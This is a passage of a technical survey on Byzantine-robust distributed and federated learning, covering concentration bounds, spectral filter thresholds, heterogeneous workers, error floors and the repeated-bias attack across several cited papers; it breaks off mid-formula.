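For linear regression with 20 parameters and 200 workers holding 100 examples each, N = 20,000. With r = 10, L is 1 and L′ is about 129. The net then has about 10⁸⁸ points, while a covariance bound at a single θ has to cover 10¹⁹ directions.

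If the noise were normal with variance σ² at every θ, a net ten times finer would raise the honest limit from 2.4σ² to about 9.7σ². With a million parameters, it would rise from 5,740σ² to about 338,000σ². A low effective rank does not shrink the net, because the net covers model positions, not noise directions. Light tails are essential because, under bounded variance alone, applying Markov's inequality at every point of the finer net would give a limit above 10¹¹¹σ², even with 20 parameters.

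### How the error grows with distance

Combined with the filter's guarantee, the uniform bound limits the error of the aggregated gradient G(θ). At every θ within distance r, and up to a constant factor, the distance between G(θ) and ∇F(θ) is at most

(√(q/N) + √(d/N)·log²(Nd))·‖θ − θ*‖ + √(q/N) + √(d/N).

The term √(d/N) is the sampling error of all N examples together. The term √(q/N) comes from the filter, whose bias is about √(q/m) times the standard deviation of one worker's gradient. Each worker averages N/m examples, so its gradient has a standard deviation of about √(m/N), and m cancels in the product to give √(q/N).

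Linear regression shows why the error has to grow with distance from the optimum θ*. Let w be an example's input, with independent normal entries of variance 1, and let ζ be the noise in its label, also with variance 1. The gradient at θ is w⟨w, θ − θ*⟩ − wζ. At distance D from θ*, the gradient's variance along θ − θ* is 2D² + 1, which is 1 at the optimum and 201 at distance 10.

A threshold set for the start of such a run is about 200 times too loose at the end, and one set for the end makes the filter remove honest workers at the start. The server doesn't know its distance from θ*, so Su and Xu also describe a stopping rule that requires only an upper limit on the corrupted fraction.

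### The training theorem and strong convexity

Su and Xu's training theorem states that, after t rounds with step size ℓ/(2L²), the distance from θ* is at most a constant times

(1 − ℓ²/(16L²))^t·‖θ₀ − θ*‖ + √(q/N) + √(d/N).

The first term shrinks exponentially, so about log N rounds are enough. The remaining error is of order √(q/N) + √(d/N). Even without corruption, no method can in general achieve an error of smaller order than √(d/N), so corruption increases the error by only a constant factor as long as q is at most of order d. In the regression example, q and d are both 20, and each term is 0.03. An earlier method by Chen, Su and Xu had an error of order √(dq/N), which is 0.14 in this example.

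Strong convexity keeps errors from accumulating without bound over successive rounds. With exact gradients, each step multiplies the distance from θ* by at most √(1 − ℓ²/(4L²)). The aggregate's error has one part that grows with this distance and one that is constant. With enough data, the growing part is too small to cancel the contraction. The constant part adds error in every round, but later steps shrink it. In linear regression, where ℓ = L = 1, these contributions total at most 16 times that of a single round.

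Without curvature, this shrinkage would not occur. If the loss were flat along one parameter and the aggregate had a constant error of 0.06 there, then with a step size of 1/2 the parameter would drift by 0.03 per round and by 300 over 10,000 rounds.

Only the population risk needs to be strongly convex. The loss on the training examples may have many local minima, because the uniform bound limits how far its gradient can be from ∇F. Su and Xu add that a quadratic penalty on the parameters, as in ridge regression, can provide curvature where the risk lacks it.

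The theorem also requires q ≤ m/4, m ≤ e^√d and N ≥ c·d²·log⁸(Nd) for some constant c. With 20 parameters, the 200 workers exceed the second limit. The third condition, with c = 1, requires about 1.8 quadrillion examples, almost entirely because of the logarithms. The theorem, like the matrix inequality behind it, therefore gives no guarantee for a system of this size.

### Why the examples must outnumber d²

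The factor d² would remain even if the logarithms disappeared, and linear regression shows where it comes from. Ignoring the label error, the gradient of the first example deviates from the true gradient by

(w₁w₁ᵀ − I)(θ − θ*).

If θ is fixed before w₁ is drawn, this deviation typically has length about √d·D. But θ may depend on the data, and if θ − θ* points along w₁, the length becomes (‖w₁‖² − 1)·D, which is about d·D because ‖w₁‖² is about d.

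With one example per worker, this single honest gradient adds about d²D²/N to the sample variance along its own direction. This addition stays below the normal variance, which is of order D², only if N is at least of order d². Larger batches don't help, because they reduce both the addition and the normal variance by the same factor, leaving their ratio at d²/N. That ratio is a harmless 0.02 in the regression example, but it rises to 50 million for a model with a million parameters and the same 20,000 examples.

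Su and Xu call this requirement inevitable for a proof that relies on uniform concentration of the sample covariance. If the scaled change in noise were sub-Gaussian, N of order d would be enough. Linear regression doesn't satisfy that stronger assumption because its gradient contains products of normal variables.

The requirement comes from the condition that the covariance of all honest gradients be small at every θ. At the θ in this example, only one gradient is extreme, and a filter could remove it without much harm.

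### Statistical rates under bounded variance

Zhu and colleagues assume only that single-example gradients have variance at most σ² in every direction, at every θ in a bounded region, and that each example's gradient changes with θ at a bounded rate, which lets them use a net over the parameters. For a strongly convex population risk, they prove that no method can guarantee an error below the order of √(q/N + d/N), and compare several aggregators with this limit.

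For the regression example, the table gives the part of the error that remains without corruption, with constants and σ set to 1. K is log(1 + 2rNL′), or about 18.

| Method | Order of the error | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit for any method | √(d/N) | 0.03 |
| Filter applied to averages of random groups | √(dK/N) | 0.13 |
| Filter with their explicit threshold formula | √(d²K/N) | 0.60 |

The explicit formula scales poorly with d because it contains d·log(d/p), where p is the chance of failure at one θ. A union bound over the net makes log(1/p) about dK, so the product is of order d². A sharper analysis of single-round filtering replaces this product with a sum, roughly d·log d + log(1/p), so the union bound adds only a term of about dK. Zhu and colleagues say it is an open question whether one more factor of K can be removed.

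The sharper analysis seems to require more workers than its rates indicate. At a single θ, it counts on the order of log(1/p) honest workers as corrupted. With the net, that number becomes at least dK, or about 355 in the example, which is more than the total of 200 workers. The theorem's stated conditions contain only the logarithm of the overall failure probability. Unless the proof avoids a plain union bound at this step, the better rate requires many more workers than parameters, however many examples each worker holds.

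Using one σ² for the whole region also loosens the bound on the final error. In linear regression with r = 10, σ² must be at least 201, although the variance at the optimum θ* is 1, so the bound is about 14 times as large as it would be with σ² = 1. Su and Xu's bound, which grows with distance, avoids this.

Zhu and colleagues also cover losses that are not convex. If the aggregate's error never exceeds Δ, then within T rounds the squared length of the true gradient falls at some point to

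2L·(F(θ₀) − F(θ*))/T + Δ²

or less. No curvature is necessary, because a step still lowers the loss whenever the true gradient is longer than Δ. But the guarantee is weaker, since a short gradient may belong to a saddle point.

### Saddle points

Yin, Chen and colleagues show in *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2019) that an adversary can exploit this. For example, the loss (x² − y²)/2 has a saddle point at the origin and gradient (x, −y), so gradient descent normally escapes by moving y away from zero. But the gradient is small near the origin, and an adversary who can shift the aggregate by Δ can reverse the sign of its second entry wherever |y| < Δ/2, which makes the saddle point look exactly like a minimum to the server.

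When the aggregated gradient is small, their algorithm, ByzantinePGD, moves the parameters a random distance, large enough to leave the region where the adversary can fake a minimum. It then runs gradient descent and checks how far the parameters have travelled. If they have moved far enough, training has escaped. Otherwise the server tries again, and accepts the point if several attempts fail. The test uses distance rather than the loss because corrupted workers could lie about the loss too. Unlike Su and Xu's adversary, this one must not be able to predict the server's random numbers.

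The analysis separates optimization from statistics. The optimization part assumes only that the aggregate's error is at most Δ at every θ. Under this assumption, ByzantinePGD takes about 1/Δ² rounds to find a point where the gradient is of order Δ and no direction has curvature below about −Δ^(2/5). No algorithm given only such inexact gradients can guarantee a gradient norm below Δ/2 or a lowest curvature above −√Δ/2.

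For the statistical part, Yin and colleagues use nets to prove uniform values of Δ for three aggregators. With the regression example's dimensions, and ignoring constants and logarithms, Δ is 0.34 for the trimmed mean, 0.23 for the coordinate-wise median and 0.06 for a spectral filter. Even with the filter, the curvature guarantee allows a downward curvature of about 0.33, so the algorithm may still return a fairly pronounced saddle point.

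Yin and colleagues assume sub-Gaussian gradients in their analysis of the filter, so they don't need Su and Xu's requirement that N exceed d². The number of parameters can then grow in proportion to the number of examples, but the result does not cover linear regression with normal inputs.

### Filtering single examples with Sever

The dependence problem is most acute in Sever, a method for centralized training by Diakonikolas and colleagues. Sever first trains a model on all the data, including the corrupted examples, until the average gradient is nearly zero. It then applies a spectral filter to the examples' gradients at those parameters, retrains and repeats until the variance is below the threshold. It therefore filters examples only at parameters fitted to those same examples.

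A corrupted example's gradient also depends on θ, and it can be zero at the parameters where the filter is applied. With 3 per cent of the spam data corrupted, 6 of 48 attacks left test errors well above 7 per cent, and as high as 13.5 per cent, after two rounds of filtering. The model classified some planted emails correctly at first, so their gradients were zero. After Sever removed other planted emails and retrained the model, the model misclassified these emails and their gradients became outliers. A third round brought the error to at most 7.4 per cent in all six cases.

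Sever's guarantee needs one set of good examples that satisfies the covariance and mean conditions at every θ. To establish this, Diakonikolas and colleagues use nets over directions and parameters, and require on the order of

d·M²·log(rβM/(σ²ε))/(σ²ε)

examples, where M is the greatest length of an example's deviation from the true gradient and β is the rate at which that deviation changes with θ. If the noise has equal variance in all directions, M² is at least of order dσ², so the number of examples is again at least of order d².

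Su and Xu object that this proof essentially assumes bounded gradients, although it was meant to cover any noise with bounded variance. They also object that it needs far more than d²L′² corrupted examples, where L′ is already of order d in linear regression. The version of *Sever* dated 31 May 2019, three weeks after Su and Xu's paper, lists the boundedness condition explicitly. Its formula still implies that the number of corrupted examples, εN, must be at least of order dM²/σ² times a logarithm.

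A server can meet that minimum by raising ε, which is only an upper limit on the corrupted fraction, and accepting the larger error of order σ√ε. In effect, the minimum keeps the guaranteed error from being smaller than the sampling error allows. With 20,000 examples, 20 parameters and M² = 40σ², however, ε would have to be about 0.5 if the constant is 1, and the guarantee would be empty. The objection to the boundedness condition matters more, because linear regression with normal inputs violates that condition.

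The same version of *Sever* gives a separate argument for models such as logistic regression and support vector machines, where the loss depends on θ only through its inner product with the example's input X. The gradient is then X multiplied by a slope, which is at most 1 for these losses. The variance of the gradients along any direction is therefore at most a constant times the mean square of the inputs along that direction. Since this holds for every θ, a single bound on the inputs is enough, and the argument does not need a net over the parameters.

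The proof still uses a net to compare average losses, but these are single numbers and easier to control than matrices. It needs accurate average gradients only at θ*. The number of examples required falls to the order of d·log(dr/ε)/ε, or about 1,500 for 20 parameters with r = 10 and ε = 0.1. This avoids the factor d² without assuming bounded or sub-Gaussian inputs. The argument does not help with squared loss, whose slope is unbounded. For linear regression, the guarantee in *Sever* needs on the order of d⁵/ε² examples.

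Diakonikolas and colleagues also analyse a slower variant that filters at every gradient step and allows a different set of good examples at each θ. This suits the case that leads to the d² requirement, where a different honest gradient is extreme at each θ.

### More parameters than examples

Modern networks often have more parameters (d) than training examples (N), so they don't meet even the weaker requirement of these uniform guarantees, that N exceed d. Where the requirement grows with d², that factor alone is a trillion examples for a million parameters and 10¹⁸ for a billion.

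Strong convexity also fails, because a strongly convex function has only one minimum. Swapping two hidden units of a network, along with their connections, leaves its output unchanged, so every minimum at which those units differ has a copy elsewhere. Adding a small quadratic penalty does not remove the copies, because the swap leaves the penalty unchanged too.

With more parameters than examples, a useful uniform bound can be false, not just hard to prove. Consider linear regression with a million parameters and 20,000 honest examples with independent normal inputs. Some θ fits every example exactly, so every honest gradient is zero there. If the labels contain no errors, gradient descent from zero reaches such a point after reducing the squared distance to θ* by only about 2 per cent. The true gradient at that point still has about 99 per cent of its original length, while the average and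 covariance of the honest gradients are both zero. Real inputs are more structured, so a network may generalize far better, but a uniform concentration bound cannot be the reason.

The filter's own guarantee still holds over many rounds because it bounds the aggregate's distance from the honest average, not from the true gradient. With a tenth of the workers corrupted and a threshold of 2.25λ, the bias is at most 0.64√λ for any honest gradients whose variance is at most λ in every direction, regardless of how training reached θ. The reasoning behind Zhu and colleagues' non-convex bound then applies to the loss on the honest workers' stored data, provided the same workers stay honest, they compute gradients on all their data, and the loss is smooth. Given enough rounds, the norm of that loss's gradient falls to about the size of the largest bias.

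This guarantee covers only how well the model fits the honest data. It does not cover performance on new data, and when many parameter settings fit equally well, it does not restrict which of them the adversary steers towards. The server also needs a valid λ in every round, and concentration bounds can no longer provide one if the workers reuse their data.

When each round uses fresh data, concentration bounds still give λ, because the union bound covers the rounds rather than a net whose size grows exponentially with d. For a large model, a threshold derived from these bounds therefore stays valid throughout training mainly when training makes a single pass over data that the adversary cannot foresee.

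## Workers with different data

The thresholds so far assume that all honest workers estimate the same gradient and differ only by chance. This often fails in federated learning, where the workers may be phones or hospitals. A children's hospital computes a different gradient from a general hospital, even if both have many patients. A filter that ignores these differences rejects honest workers with unusual data as attackers, but loosening the threshold enough to keep them also lets larger attacks through.

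### Two sources of honest spread

An honest worker's gradient has three parts,

g_i = ∇F + h_i + z_i,

where ∇F is the average gradient over all workers' data, h_i is the offset that comes from worker i's own data, and z_i is sampling noise. Along any direction, the expected variance across workers is the variance of the noise plus the variance of the offsets. Averaging b examples instead of one divides the noise variance by b. It leaves the offsets unchanged, because a larger batch only estimates the worker's own gradient more precisely.

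Larger batches can therefore make a filter reject honest workers. With 20 parameters and normal noise, the distance cut-off is 8.2σ. An honest worker with an offset of 3σ has an average squared distance of 29σ² from the centre, well below the squared cut-off of 68σ², so it nearly always passes. If every worker uses batches 16 times as large, the noise shrinks to a quarter, and a cut-off set for identical workers shrinks in proportion, to 2.1σ. The offset is still 3σ, so the server now rejects this worker in almost every round, although its gradients have become more accurate.

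A spectral filter is less sensitive to a single unusual worker but has the same trouble with groups. Suppose all 200 workers are honest, and 20 of them serve a minority whose data shift their gradients by 10σ in one direction. The variance in that direction is 10σ², almost exactly what 20 corrupted workers produced at the same distance. This exceeds the threshold for identical workers with 20 parameters, which is 2.25 times 2.4σ², or 5.4σ². The filter's first pass typically removes about 70 per cent of the minority's weight, which moves the average by 0.7σ towards the majority.

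To keep honest workers whose data differ, the server has to allow for heterogeneity in its eigenvalue limit. If the noise covariance has a top eigenvalue of at most λ₀ and the offsets have variance at most G² in every direction, then by the triangle inequality the covariance of the honest gradients has a top eigenvalue of at most (√λ₀ + G)². For the minority, G is 3σ, which raises the limit from 2.4σ² to 21σ² and the proven bound on the filter's bias from 1.0σ to 2.9σ. Larger batches shrink λ₀ but cannot bring the bias bound below 0.64G.

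### Random batches from stored data

In *Byzantine-Resilient SGD in High Dimensions on Heterogeneous Data*, Data and Diggavi (2020) derive a limit of this kind without assuming anything about where the data came from. Each worker keeps a fixed dataset and draws a new random batch from it in every round. The batch noise is therefore independent of earlier rounds even though the worker reuses its data, so a single-round bound applies at whatever parameters training has reached. The adversary may corrupt different workers in every round but must choose them before seeing that round's gradients.

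Concentration cannot bound the differences between the workers' stored datasets, so Data and Diggavi assume that every worker's full gradient is always within G of ∇F.

Their theorem gives up a fraction a of the workers in addition to the corrupted fraction ε. Except with probability exp(−a²(1−ε)m/16), at least (1 − ε − a)m honest gradients have a top eigenvalue, measured around their own mean, of at most

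(24s²/(ba))·(1 + d/((1 − ε − a)m)) + 16G²,

where s² limits the average squared length of the noise in a single example's gradient. Each part has its own source:

- The factor s²/b is the sampling noise of one worker, which disappears if workers use all their data in every round.
- The factor 1/a grows as the server gives up fewer workers, because it then has to keep more extreme gradients.
- The term d/((1 − ε − a)m) is the overstatement that arises when parameters outnumber workers. It multiplies s²/b, so larger batches can compensate for too few workers. If s² stays the same, going from 20 parameters to a million takes batches about 5,600 times as large. If the noise per direction stays the same instead, s² itself grows 50,000-fold, and the theorem requires batches about 280 million times as large.
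- The term 16G² depends on neither the batch size nor the number of workers.

The proof first extends the subset lemma of Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant to workers with different distributions. This bounds how far gradients deviate from their own workers' means, with a constant of 4. The proof then replaces the separate means with one common mean by applying (x + y)² ≤ 2x² + 2y² twice, which raises the constant to 24 and adds 16G² to the bound.

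Measuring deviations from ∇F improves the constants from 24 and 16 to 8 and 2, because the inequality is then used only once. This still bounds the variance around the sample mean, which is never larger than the average squared deviation from any other point. The theorem also uses the total noise variance, dσ² in the running example, although the variance in one direction, σ², is enough for the lemma. The table shows the effect of both changes for 20 parameters, 200 workers and ε = a = 0.1.

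| Derivation | Limit on the top eigenvalue | Chance that it holds in one round is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem as stated | 5,400σ² + 16G² | 11% |
| With the variance in one direction | 270σ² + 16G² | 11% |
| Also measured from ∇F | 90σ² + 2G² | 11% |
| Length limit and matrix Bernstein, measured from ∇F | 44σ² + 2G² | 99% |

The 11 per cent comes from the exponent a²(1 − ε)m/16, which is only 0.11 for 200 workers. The filter requires ε + a to be at most 1/4, so a can rise to 0.15, which raises the guaranteed chance only to 22 per cent. With 10,000 workers and a = 0.1, the guaranteed chance is 99.6 per cent.

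Even that covers only one round. The training theorem multiplies the failure probability by the number of rounds, so with 10,000 workers it guarantees nothing after 277 rounds. For 99 per cent confidence over 10,000 rounds, the system needs about 24,600 workers, which is feasible for a network of phones but not for a group of hospitals.

The last row of the table uses the cruder argument that earlier gave a limit of 22σ² for identical workers. That argument does not require workers to have identical distributions, so it is more useful to a small federation. Over 10,000 rounds, its limit rises to about 150σ² + 2G².

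Under Data and Diggavi's training theorem, the average squared length of the true gradient falls to the order of

s²/(bm) + G² + (ε + a)·λ,

where λ is their covariance limit. If workers use all their data in every round, the result holds with certainty and the remaining error is of order G². The separate G² term is cautious. It allows the retained workers' average gradient to differ from ∇F by as much as G, but the offsets of all workers sum to zero. Leaving out 40 of 200 workers can therefore move the average by at most 40G/160, or a quarter of G.

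### Several local steps

Federated systems often save communication by letting each worker take several steps on its own data before it reports back. In a second paper, Data and Diggavi (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient High-Dimensional Federated Learning*, extend the theorem to H local steps. The server filters the sums of the workers' H gradients, and the limit becomes

(25H²s²/(ba))·(1 + 4d/(3K)) + 28H²G²,

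where K is the number of workers the server contacts in that round.

A worker with unusual data has gradients that are offset in a similar direction at every step. Over H local steps, its total offset therefore grows in proportion to H, and its contribution to the variance in proportion to H². If the noise were independent across steps, its variance would grow only in proportion to H. The theorem allows the noise variance to grow as H² because earlier noise changes the worker's parameters, which affects each later local gradient.

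The theorem uses a step size proportional to 1/H to limit this drift. With this step size, the number of communication rounds required does not fall as H grows, and the remaining squared error increases in proportion to H. The theorem shows that filtering can work with local steps, but not that local steps save communication. Data and Diggavi expect faster convergence under the stronger assumption that all gradients have bounded length.

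The failure probability now depends on K. If the server contacts 200 phones per round, the chance of success is again about 11 per cent, even if 10,000 phones take part overall.

### The error floor

The (f, κ) criterion limits a rule's squared bias to κ times the spread of the honest gradients, measured as their average squared distance from the honest mean. With very large batches, this spread comes only from differences in the workers' data. If G² now stands for the average squared offset, the bias is at most √κ·G.

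No rule can have κ below f/(m − 2f), because two different situations can look identical to the server. Suppose 180 workers send 0 and 20 send D.

1. The 20 workers are corrupted. All honest vectors are 0, so their spread is zero and a robust rule has to return exactly 0.
2. The 20 workers are honest but have unusual data, and 20 of the workers that send 0 are corrupted. The honest average is 20D/180 = D/9, and the honest spread is (1/9)·(8/9)·D² = 8D²/81.

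The server receives the same vectors in both cases, so it returns 0 in both. In the second case its squared error is D²/81, an eighth of the spread of the honest workers' vectors, so κ must be at least 0.125. The same calculation with f corrupted workers out of m gives a lower bound of f/(m − 2f) on κ.

The argument also applies to training as a whole. Let 180 workers report gradients of the loss θ²/2 and 20 report gradients of (θ − D)²/2. The correct solution is 0 in the first situation and D/9 in the second, so any final θ is at least D/18 from one of them. In that situation, the true gradient at θ has norm at least D/18, which equals 0.18G. More data, larger batches and longer training do not help because the reported gradients are the same in both situations. The floor on the squared gradient is G²/4 times f/(m − 2f), which shrinks as corruption becomes rarer, unlike Data and Diggavi's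 bound of order G².

In some problems the offsets grow as the parameters move away from the solution, so no fixed G is large enough. A more general condition limits the average squared offset to G² + B²‖∇F‖², where ∇F is now the honest workers' average gradient. Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression*, cite a proof by Allouah and colleagues (2023) that under this condition no method can tolerate a corrupted fraction of 1/(2 + B²) or more.

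An example with 200 workers shows how this limit arises. Of these, 160 have a constant loss and therefore a zero gradient, 20 report gradients of (θ − c)²/2, and 20 report gradients of (θ + c)²/2. One of the two groups of 20 is corrupted, but the server cannot tell which. Among the 180 honest workers, the average gradient comes entirely from the honest group of 20, and the spread is exactly 8 times the square of that average. The condition therefore holds with G = 0 and B² = 8, for which the breakdown fraction is 1/10. The correct solution is c or −c, depending on which group is honest, and because c can be arbitrarily large, the error has no upper limit.

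### Averaging similar gradients first

Krum's value of κ for the 200 workers lies between 1.2 and 6.6, far above the minimum of 0.125. Nearest-neighbour mixing, which Allouah and colleagues introduced in 2023, can narrow such gaps. Before aggregation, the server replaces each vector with the average of its m − f nearest vectors, counting the vector itself. According to Toso and colleagues, this reduces κ to the order of f/m, the best possible order, for any robust rule.

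The gain comes from the large overlap between neighbourhoods. The neighbours of an honest vector and the full honest set both contain m − f vectors, and they differ in at most f of them. Any corrupted neighbour is at least as close as the honest vector it displaced, so its effect on the average is limited. If V is the average squared distance of the honest vectors from their mean, mixing reduces it to at most 8f/(m − f)·V. The combined rule then has

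κ′ ≤ (8f/(m − f))·(κ + 1).

With 20 corrupted workers out of 200, the first factor is 0.89. Mixing raises Krum's proven limit from 6.6 to 6.8 and MultiKrum's from 2.6 to 3.2, so it improves neither guarantee, although it may still help in practice. With only 2 corrupted workers, the factor is 0.08 and mixing lowers Krum's limit from about 6 to 0.6, so the proven benefit is large when corruption is rare.

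Random grouping, by contrast, does not improve a rule that is already optimal. Averaging random pairs halves the spread of the honest vectors but leaves up to 20 corrupted vectors among 100. The smallest possible κ rises from 0.125 to 0.33, which more than offsets the reduction in spread.

### Heterogeneity during training

Most analyses fix G and B in advance. Toso and colleagues derive them for linear regression, in which each honest worker i has its own best parameters θ_i* and draws τ fresh examples in every round. The differences between honest gradients have three sources:

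- Differences between the θ_i* contribute the same amount throughout training.
- Label noise contributes a variance proportional to 1/τ.
- Each worker's inputs have a slightly different sample covariance. This error is multiplied by the distance from the solution, so it is largest early in training. Its variance is also proportional to 1/τ.

Only the third source makes the spread grow with the gradient, so B² is of order 1/τ up to logarithms, and the server can reduce B² with larger batches.

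This changes how the threshold should move during training. In the earlier regression example with normal inputs, the variance of a single example's gradient was 201 at distance 10 from the optimum and 1 at the optimum. Suppose the workers' best parameters also vary along that direction, with variance 0.25. The total variance between honest workers is then as follows.

| Batch size | Variance between the θ_i* | At distance 10 | At the average optimum |
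|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 2.01 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 2.27 | 0.27 |
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

With heterogeneity and batches of 100, a threshold set at the start of training is about 9 times too loose by the end, compared with 200 times without heterogeneity. With batches of 10,000, it is nearly right throughout. Heterogeneity makes the threshold more stable only by keeping it high.

The result depends on all workers' inputs having the same covariance. If the input variance along this direction differs between workers with a standard deviation of 0.3, the offsets at distance 10 have a variance of 9, whatever the batch size. Large batches therefore remove B only when workers differ in their labels but not in their input covariance.

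The theorem also requires large batches. In each round, every worker needs at least on the order of (R² + 1)² examples, times a logarithmic factor, where R is the largest input norm. Under the assumed covariance, R² is at least d. With d = 20 parameters, 10,000 rounds and 99 per cent confidence, each worker needs about 10,000 examples per round if the unspecified constants equal 1. The final error still contains κ times the squared differences between the θ_i*, as the error floor requires.

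*Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, avoids the floor by changing the goal of training. Each worker fits its own final layer, while all workers learn the earlier layers together, and the server aggregates only the gradients of these shared layers. The analysis assumes that one set of shared layers suits every honest worker. At that solution, every honest worker's expected gradient for the shared layers is zero, so the persistent heterogeneity term disappears from the bound.

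This is consistent with the lower bound, whose argument requires honest workers whose gradients still differ at the solution. But if the shared layers do not suit some worker's data, its gradients remain different, and the server again cannot distinguish it from an attacker.

### Spectral methods for unlike workers

Mishra (2025) claims in *Spectral Sentinel* that the Marchenko–Pastur law from random matrix theory can distinguish differences among honest workers from attacks. The law applies to a matrix of independent entries with equal variance σ². As the number of rows n and the number of columns d grow in a fixed ratio, the distribution of the sample covariance's eigenvalues approaches a known limit. The upper edge of this limiting distribution is σ²(1 + √(d/n))², which is the bound given earlier for normal noise, without its safety margin. *Spectral Sentinel* compares the eigenvalues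 of the received gradients' covariance with this distribution and looks for attackers if the eigenvalues do not fit.

Mishra's theorem extends the law to honest workers with very different data, assuming only that no coordinate has variance above σ². This assumption is too weak because the variances may still differ greatly between parameters, as in the networks that Xie and colleagues measured, where the top eigenvalues fell roughly as a power of their rank. Offsets also cause departures from the law. With 20 parameters and 200 honest workers, the law's upper edge is 1.7σ², but the minority of 20 workers produces an eigenvalue of about 10σ². The proof sketch relies on independence between workers and overlooks the law's conditions on the entries within each gradient.

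Other parts of the paper do not hold up either:

- The formula for the edge uses n/d where this covariance matrix requires d/n. For 64 workers and 345 million parameters, it puts the edge at about σ² instead of 5.4 million σ².
- The algorithm searches for attackers only if the whole distribution fits badly or more than f eigenvalues lie beyond the edge. Twenty workers that add the same shift to honest-looking noise create only one such eigenvalue, which need not trigger either test.
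- Mishra states that detection becomes impossible when σ²f² reaches 0.25. But multiplying the loss by 10 multiplies σ² by 100 without making attacks any harder to detect, so no fixed number can mark this boundary.

In Mishra's main comparison, with 50 workers, 40 per cent of them corrupted, Spectral Sentinel averaged 78.4 per cent accuracy over 12 attacks, compared with 63.4 per cent for the best existing methods. Four methods share the 63.4 figure and another four share 58.4, which would be a surprising coincidence. The experiments used 32 to 64 workers and models with 22 to 345 million parameters. Mishra measured accuracy and detection rates but did not compare an honest spectrum with the law, so the experiments do not test the central claim.

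*SpectralKrum* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports more modest results. The method finds the main directions of the last 50 aggregated gradients and runs Krum on the new gradients' components in those directions. It then rejects any selected gradient whose component outside those directions is longer than a threshold set from the past aggregates.

The tests used CIFAR-10 and 100 workers, many of which held images from only a few of the ten classes. Ten workers took part in each round. The table gives the accuracy, averaged over all training rounds, for the runs with two attackers.

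| Attack | SpectralKrum | MultiKrum | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5% | 51.7% | 57.8% |
| Wrong labels | 39.0% | 50.4% | 57.1% |
| Shift within the honest variation | 48.7% | 50.8% | 56.4% |
| Reversed gradients | 49.7% | 50.9% | 52.1% |
| Shift designed to evade spectral filters | 49.7% | 51.0% | 39.6% |

SpectralKrum clearly beat the geometric median only under the last attack, where MultiKrum did slightly better than SpectralKrum without a spectral step. Tripathi and colleagues explain that wrong labels and small shifts produce gradients inside the honest subspace, so the length of the component outside that subspace can't be used to detect them.

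A second problem, shown in the first row, is that SpectralKrum was 13 points less accurate than the geometric median even without an attack. Wrong labels reduced the geometric median's accuracy by less than one point. Much of SpectralKrum's loss probably comes from discarding honest workers. Krum favours gradients near the centre of the group, and a threshold based on past aggregates, in which differences between workers largely cancel, is too strict for single workers.

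## What a correct threshold still lets through

Even if the server knows the honest variance exactly and sets a safe threshold, its aggregate can still be biased. No rule can remove all of this bias, because the server could receive the same vectors even if the honest workers' true gradient were different.

### The limit for any rule

Suppose the honest values of a single parameter could follow either of two distributions. Under the first, each honest value is 3.2σ with probability 1/9 and zero otherwise, which gives a variance of σ² and a mean of 0.35σ. The second is its mirror image, with a mean of −0.35σ. On average, 20 of the 180 honest workers send the nonzero value, and the 20 corrupted workers send its opposite. The server then receives 20 values at 3.2σ, 20 at −3.2σ and 160 zeros under both distributions, so whatever it returns is at least 0.35σ from one of the two means.

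The received values have a variance of 2.0σ², so the server can tell that some are corrupted, but not on which side. For a general corrupted fraction, the same construction gives an unavoidable error of

σ·√(ε/(1 − 2ε)),

which is of order √ε. If the honest sample variance is σ², the proven bias limit of the spectral filter is √(k + 1) times this, or 1.8 times for k = 2.25. No other rule could improve on that guarantee by a larger factor.

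The number of large honest values varies by chance, and the adversary can match that number only when it is at most 20, which happens in just over half of all rounds. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* makes large values rarer to account for this variation. Its theorem states that the squared error is at least ερ², where ρ² bounds the average squared distance between two honest vectors. However, the proof gives a squared gap of only ερ²/4 between the two means, so an answer halfway between them has a squared error of ερ²/16. The proof therefore establishes the order √ε for the error, but not the theorem's constant.

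More workers do not reduce this error. Diakonikolas and Kane explain that it depends on how much probability the adversary can move and how far out that probability can lie. Two distributions can produce the same corrupted data if they differ in at most a fraction ε/(1 − ε) of their probability, which is 1/9 for ε = 0.1. If only the variance is bounded, that ninth can lie far from the centre and move the mean a long way. Two normal distributions that differ in a ninth of their probability have means 0.28σ apart, so any estimator must be off by at least 0.14σ for one of them.

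### A small bias repeated every round

An adversary can add the same bias in every round. Suppose the loss is μθ²/2, so the true gradient is μθ, and the adversary shifts every aggregate by δ. Training then settles where μθ + δ = 0, and the loss there is δ²/(2μ) above its minimum. With δ = 0.35σ, this excess is about 0.06σ²/μ, and further rounds do not reduce it.

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, showed early on how much damage such shifts can do. They trained an image classifier with about a million parameters on CIFAR-10, using 51 workers that sent updated parameters instead of gradients. The corrupted workers, about 20 per cent of the total, shifted every parameter by one standard deviation. Without an attack, the model reached 59.6 per cent accuracy. The reported accuracy losses must be percentages of that figure, not percentage points, because one of them exceeds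 59.6.

| Rule | Relative loss of accuracy | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% | 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 29% |
| Krum | 66% | 20% |

The plain average did best because the honest workers diluted the shift to about 0.2 standard deviations. Krum can select a corrupted vector and use it undiluted. This result doesn't justify plain averaging, because a single extreme vector can still control the average.

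A spectral filter on the entire gradient would have an advantage over these rules. If 20 of 200 workers shift their gradients by σ in each of a million parameters, each of those gradients moves 1,000σ along the same direction, which the filter easily detects. The adversary would have to use a smaller shift, but could still repeat it every round.

*Learning from History* proves that this weakness affects every method whose output stays the same when the workers' identities are shuffled in each round, including any rule that uses only data from the current round. The proof repeats the two-distribution construction throughout training and shows that the final loss must exceed the minimum by an amount of order εσ²/μ, which grows without limit as the curvature μ shrinks.

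The theorem requires at least 4(1 + log t) corrupted workers for t rounds, because the adversary has to match the honest values in all of them. With 20 corrupted workers, it covers only 54 rounds. Covering 10,000 rounds requires 41 corrupted workers, or about 410 workers in total at ε = 0.1.

### What worker momentum changes

ByzantineSGD and SafeguardSGD answer the repeated bias by adding up each worker's gradients. *Learning from History* proposes a simpler form of memory, in which each worker sends a running average of its own gradients,

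m_t = (1 − β)·g_t + β·m_{t−1},

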